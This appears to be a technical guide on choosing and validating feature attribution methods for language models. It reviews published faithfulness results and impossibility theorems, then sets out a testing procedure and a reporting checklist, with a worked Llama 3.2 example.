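| Generated sentence | Share from "3 boxes of 4" | Share from "gives away 5" | Share from "starts with 12" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She starts with 12 pens | 0.9 | 0.1 | none |
| She has 7 left | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

By direct scores, "gives away 5" is three times as important to the answer as "3 boxes of 4". The graph also counts each phrase's influence through the intermediate sentence, so "3 boxes of 4" gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and "gives away 5" gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36.

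Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five ways of calculating the direct scores, on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models. The tasks were school mathematics, questions that require several facts, and listing facts from a prompt without repeating any. They replaced prompt sentences with an end-of-text marker, highest-scoring first, and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE improved on the direct scores in all 80 comparisons in their main results, by an average of 16% on mathematics and 11% on the other two tasks.

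These are some of the results for the multi-fact questions, where a lower area under the curve is better:

| Source of the direct scores | Llama 3 8B: direct | Llama 3 8B: CAGE | Qwen 3 8B: direct | Qwen 3 8B: CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.474 | 0.412 | 0.395 | 0.361 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.470 | 0.418 | 0.383 | 0.369 |
| Replacing one sentence at a time | 0.341 | 0.307 | 0.305 | 0.230 |

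The source of the direct scores mattered more than the graph. Sentence replacement without the graph beat integrated gradients with the graph on both models. The test favours sentence replacement, since both replace sentences with the same marker, but the gap is large. A developer who can run the model once for each sentence should probably improve the direct scores before adding a graph.

On the mathematics problems, Walker and Ewetz inserted irrelevant sentences and checked whether each original sentence received within 50% of an equal share of the attribution. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. This test is closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness, because a model could rely much more on one necessary sentence than another, or take a shortcut that skips one.

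CAGE's normalisation also hides how much each generated sentence depended on the prompt, because the influences on a sentence always sum to 1, even if the model would have written it anyway. Discarding negative scores removes evidence that counted against a step. But Walker and Ewetz report that results were substantially worse when they allowed negative scores or dropped the normalisation.

Newer methods extend the idea to longer reasoning and other kinds of input. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two from the same year. FlashTrace follows influence back through a limited number of reasoning steps, and FlowTracer treats influence as a flow towards the answer. The paper's own method, VTRACE, follows every route in models that take images as well as text. It calculates direct scores from attention weights and value vectors, and multiplies a route's score by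 a constant for each further step. This constant sets how much long routes count.

In one example, a model's answer depends on an officer's cap in a photograph. The cap influences the answer through many weak routes, including the generated words "wearing" and "badge". Direct scores rank the cap 164th of 176 image patches, following only the strongest route ranks it 51st, and adding up all the routes ranks it 2nd.

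VTRACE also corrects an imbalance between images and text. When Yuan and colleagues ranked image patches and words together, existing methods often put answer options and punctuation above the relevant part of the image. VTRACE measures how far the response's probability falls when all the image patches or all the words are hidden, and rescales the image scores to match.

On MMStar, a set of visual questions, Yuan and colleagues removed the highest-scoring patches and words and measured the area under the probability curve, where lower is better. VTRACE scored 0.180, FlashTrace 0.204 and attention rollout 0.273. The test measured the probability of the whole response, including the reasoning. If it had measured only the final answer and left the original reasoning in place, the model could have copied what it needed from it, and the test would have missed much of the influence VTRACE is meant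 to find.

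## How to choose an attribution method for a task

Basu and Chakraborty turn their win rates into a table of recommendations. For English, they recommend attention for short sentiment texts, topic classification (except with Mistral) and natural language inference (NLI), the sentence-pair task in e-SNLI. For long texts, they say either attention or the gradient works. Fixed rules like these would save developers a lot of testing, so they are worth checking against the win rates.

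The table counts results across the seven models. A win rate above 55% is ICE's threshold for positive evidence.

| Dataset | Recommended method | Attention beat the gradient under deletion | Attention passed 55% under both operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Attention | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| IMDB | Either | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| e-SNLI | Attention | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| AG News | Attention, or the gradient for Mistral | 6 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

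A developer who follows these rules will usually choose the better of the two methods, but it is often not good enough. On SST-2, attention's win rate passed 55% under both operators only in Qwen and Mistral. With LFM2, the recommended method had win rates of 45.4% and 45.5%, slightly worse than random. On IMDB, neither method reached 55% under deletion in GPT-2, LFM2 or Llama 3.1.

The NLI rule fits the results best, but it gives the wrong answer for both Llama models. Attention failed under infill in Llama 3.2. In Llama 3.1 it passed, but the gradient did better under both operators. The counts probably also overstate how accurate the rules are, because Basu and Chakraborty derived the rules from the same results.

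The paper's advice for other languages often amounts to choosing a different model. For German, it suggests attention with Qwen and notes that the other models perform poorly. That doesn't help a developer who has to explain a model already in use. The paper's advice that practitioners verify faithfulness on their own configuration is better.

### What the impossibility result rules out

Choosing a method with strong mathematical guarantees doesn't remove the need for this testing. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that for some questions, such guarantees don't make a method better than guessing. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. Linear here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each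 feature's score depends only on its own function.

An invented example with one feature shows the problem. The feature's value is 1 and its baseline is 0. Each model's output changes linearly between the values in the table.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |

A complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in all three models, because the output rises by 1 between the baseline and the real input. But increasing the feature slightly raises the output of model A, doesn't change that of model B, and lowers that of model C, so nobody could tell the effect of a slight increase from the score.

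The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether a model behaves in a certain way near an input. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that it is absent, each for the least favourable model. Then:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin does equally well, with 0.5 for both.

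The result depends on three conditions. The possible models must include ones that are piecewise linear away from the input, as many neural networks can be. The baseline must lie outside the range of changes being considered. The user must also want a guarantee that holds for every possible model, which is a demanding standard because training doesn't select for the most misleading models.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, but no text datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

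The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's description of it, which is that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties. It doesn't cover attention weights or gradient norms, because they aren't complete, but that isn't evidence that they are reliable. It also doesn't rule out using integrated gradients to predict what happens when the baseline replaces a word, because that change is outside the range the theorem covers. Integrated gradients could predict the effect of that replacement well even if they poorly predict the effect of changing "good" to "decent".

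Completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the correct total, is also a poor way to choose between methods. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied integrated gradients to OLMoE, a model in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Even with 200 integration points, the scores typically missed the correct total by 47%. Yet the rankings beat random orders for 91% of output tokens in a deletion test, and the size of the error was only weakly related to the test results.

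### Defining the question

Since a method can be good for one question and useless for another, the developer has to define the question before comparing methods. Nguyen proposes an "Attribution Contract" that specifies five things:

- **Score:** the quantity to explain, such as a logit or log-probability.
- **Conditioning:** what stays fixed, such as the instructions or the words already generated.
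- **Output:** the token, label or passage to explain.
- **Process:** how the model generates the output, for example one token at a time.
- **Eligible features:** the parts of the input that can receive a score.

These choices can change the attributions considerably. On 120 factual questions, Nguyen found that OLMoE's own generated words received 29% of the total attribution, compared with 25% for the user's question. Someone investigating a false statement in a summary might see high scores on the summary's earlier words and wrongly conclude that the source document didn't matter, a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. When Nguyen excluded the generated words from scoring, nearly half of the top five prompt tokens changed on average. Explaining the log-probability instead of the logit also reordered the prompt tokens, with a rank correlation of only 0.57.

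The faithfulness test should perturb only the tokens eligible for attribution and measure the same score that the attribution explains. For a generated answer, this means measuring the probability of the original answer after the perturbation rather than generating a new one.

### The procedure

1. Write down the contract, and decide whether the explanation should show which words the output depended on, which words were enough to support it, or both.
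2. List the methods that the available access and computing budget allow.
3. Draw several hundred examples from the real task, using the real prompt. Check that the model does the task clearly better than guessing.
4. Use half the examples to compare methods. Run sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests under deletion and retrieval infill, and compare each rationale with random token sets of the same size.
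5. Plant a word that determines the label, and check that each method ranks it near the top.
6. For the property that matters, choose the method whose lower win rate across the two operators is highest. Confirm the result on the other half of the examples.
7. If no method passes, report that.

Splitting the examples matters because the best of several methods can look good by chance. With 100 examples and five useless methods, the highest average win rate would typically be about 53%.

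The options in step 2 depend mainly on access:

| Access | Methods | Model runs per output |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Attention, attention × gradient, gradient norm, input × gradient | 1 forward, at most 1 backward |
| Weights and gradients, with more computing time | Integrated gradients | Usually 20–300 forward and backward |
| Probabilities of a chosen output | Leave-one-out or ContextCite | One per part of the input plus one, or at least 32 |
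| Generated text only | Removing sentences and comparing the new text with the old | At least one per sentence |

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* tests explanations when only text is available. It uses a second model to judge whether the new text still supports the original sentence. Comprehensiveness is harder to measure this way, because the tested model may have learned the facts in training and still repeat them after the relevant sentence is removed.

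Running all four tests on 500 examples with 50 random sets takes 100,000 model runs. All methods can share the same random sets, so each additional method needs only 2,000 more runs, plus the computation for its scores. Basu and Chakraborty report about 15 minutes per model and dataset on one consumer graphics card, so the full set of tests might take an hour or two for a similar model.

### Choosing tests that can be trusted

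The procedure is reliable only if its tests are. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, measured how often six tests rated a real attribution above random scores, using BERT and an older type of network on three classification datasets. Comprehensiveness rated the real attribution higher in about 76% of cases and sufficiency in about 74%. A test that only checked whether removing the top token changed the predicted label did so in about 9%, mostly because the label rarely changes.

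Those percentages rest on the assumption that real attributions are more faithful than random ones, and ICE's results give good reason to doubt it. If a fifth of the attributions were worse than random, a perfect test would score only 80%. The experiment is better evidence that changes in probability are worth measuring than it is of how accurate any test is.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, avoided this assumption by changing the facts encoded in a model. One copy might encode that Rihanna is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. A good metric should give a higher score to the explanation that matches the occupation encoded in the copy being tested.

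One study tested seven metrics for explanations written in words, using two models on four tasks. No metric beat chance in all eight combinations of model and task. The most reliable one, which rewords the model's written reasoning and measures the effect on its answer, beat chance in five. Another metric replaces the reasoning with dots. On fact-checking, it picked the right explanation 82.4% of the time for Qwen 2.5 but only 28.0% for Gemma 2. A metric that works on one model may therefore fail on another.

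When the dots test counted only changed answers, its score for Qwen fell from 82.4% to 0.8%. Ties probably explain most of that fall. Two explanations tie if neither test changes the answer, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. Some of the low scores on other tasks may come from edits that didn't work. Zaman and Srivastava found that on analogy questions, the edited models often assigned the supposedly faithful explanation a lower probability than the other one.

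These results don't transfer directly to token scores, but they support checking a test on the model in question. The developer can use the planted word to do this, by comparing two rationales of the same length, one with the word and one without. If the test doesn't usually favour the rationale with the word, its results on ordinary text deserve little weight.

The protocol from Bastings and colleagues requires training the model on the planted word, which may take too much compute for a large text generator. The developer could instead put the rule in the prompt, for example by telling the model to answer "negative" whenever a made-up word appears. Bastings and colleagues didn't test this version, and the developer would have to confirm that the model follows the rule.

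A method that passes could still miss the effect of something absent. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* describes a related check on features inside GPT-2. Attributions identified the affected features with a score of 0.792 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) when a clause expressing sentiment was added to a neutral sentence, but only 0.520 when the sentiment word was deleted from a sentence.

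### When the operators agree or disagree

The next table interprets the sufficiency results. "High" means clearly above 55%, and "low" means around 50% or below.

| Deletion | Infill | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The rationale supports the prediction both in a short text and among unrelated words | Check comprehensiveness and the planted word |
| High | Low | Inserted words outweigh the rationale, or the rationale mainly helps the model handle a shortened text | List the selected tokens and look for a method that passes both tests |
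| Low | High | Deletion damages the text so much that no rationale stands out | Try longer rationales and less severe deletion |
| Near 50% | Near 50% | The ranking is poor, or the evidence is so widespread that random tokens are also enough | Check comprehensiveness |
| Far below 50% | Far below 50% | The method favours unhelpful tokens, or many comparisons end in ties | Count the ties, and reject the method if they don't explain the result |

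Agreement between the two perturbation operators is evidence of faithfulness but not proof, since they can share a bias. Suppose a model needs the full stop to separate two sentences. A rationale that includes the full stop could beat most random sets of tokens under both operators, even if its other words had little to do with the answer.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* also requires that the model was trained to handle the altered text. Two perturbation operators can agree perfectly even when this condition isn't met.

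Agreement between attribution methods is even weaker evidence of faithfulness. In the GPT-2 experiment, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and input × gradient had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but all had correlations below 0.3 with the measured effects of changing the features. The methods may have had similar weaknesses. One way to look for a shared bias toward certain words or positions is to use data in which no word or position predicts the label, as *Explanation Bias is a Product* does.

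### A decision for Llama 3.2

Suppose a developer wants to know which words influence Llama 3.2's decision about whether one sentence follows from another. The score is the log-probability of the label the model chose. Only tokens in the two sentences are eligible for attribution, and the instructions stay fixed. The developer has full access to the model and is considering attention and the gradient.

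The developer should first measure the model's accuracy, because Basu and Chakraborty give no figure for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI. With three labels and 500 examples, accuracy below about 37% would be hard to distinguish from guessing, and the developer should then fix the prompt or use another model before explaining any answers.

If the model can do the task, the published sufficiency results clearly favor the gradient over attention. The lower of the gradient's two win rates is 83.4%, compared with 42.6% for attention.

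Under deletion, attention leads by 2.7 points, but this is a poor reason to choose it, because the 95% confidence interval for attention's win rate (82.1% to 90.7%) includes the gradient's 83.7%. Under infill, the gradient leads by 40.8 points. The developer should therefore choose the gradient for now, although the general rule for NLI is to use attention.

The choice is provisional because these win rates measure only sufficiency, and Basu and Chakraborty don't specify which gradient formula they used. The developer should repeat the test with the exact formula and prompt, then add tests for comprehensiveness and for finding a planted word. If the gradient passes for sufficiency but not for comprehensiveness, its highlights can still be labelled as words that were enough to support the answer, but not as the words the answer depended on. If it also fails to find the planted word, neither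 method has passed.

### When to test words directly

Attribution is most useful when nobody knows which words to suspect, or when there are too many to test individually. If the question is about a particular word, direct ablation is usually better because it answers the question without relying on an attribution method. To find out whether a classifier treats the director's name "Marlowe" as praise, for example, a developer can remove or replace the name in several hundred reviews and measure the change in probability. The developer should still try more than one replacement.

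Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend querying the model directly, and they calculate how many runs this takes for numerical features. Suppose the output can't change faster than *L* times the change in a feature. The developer tries *n* random changes of up to δ and looks for an effect of at least ε. The test never reports an effect when there is none, and it detects a real one with probability:

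sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (*L*δ))ⁿ

With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. But testing ten features together requires roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%, because the number of combinations grows quickly.

For a passage of eight sentences, leave-one-out needs only nine runs. Testing every pair takes another 28, and helps when two sentences contain the same evidence. For a long document, a developer can use an attribution method that needs little compute to pick 20 sentences, then delete each one in turn. This can confirm that a highlighted sentence mattered, but it can't rule out that sentences outside those 20 mattered too.

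### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution, though it is not an established standard. The table applies it to the Llama 3.2 case.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, instruction-tuned; log-probability of the chosen label |
| Parts of the input | Tokens in the two sentences, with the top 20% highlighted |
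| Baseline | None for the gradient norm; zero for input × gradient |
| Meaning of a missing token | None in the gradient itself; deletion and retrieval infill in the tests |
| Path or sampling method | Gradient at the real input only |
| Mathematical properties | Scores don't have to add up to the change in output |
| Approximation and randomness | 500 examples, 50 random sets per example, and the random seeds |
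| Sanity check | Comparison with attributions from a model with randomised weights or labels |
| Faithfulness and stability | Sufficiency win rates of 83.7% and 83.4%; comprehensiveness and stability still to be measured |
| Known failure modes | Saturation and a possible preference for early words |

The sanity check can detect a method whose scores hardly depend on what the model learned. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes an experiment on image classifiers in which only two of the tested methods fully passed. Several others produced similar pictures whether the model was trained or had random weights. Chaszczewicz cautions that a failure may be specific to one combination of method, model and task.

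The checklist requires at least one measure of faithfulness but not a comparison with random tokens. A report on a language model should add that comparison, with confidence intervals for each operator. It should also include the exact prompt, the model's accuracy and the results for every method tried, including those that failed. If no method passed, the developer should publish the direct ablation results and leave out the highlights.
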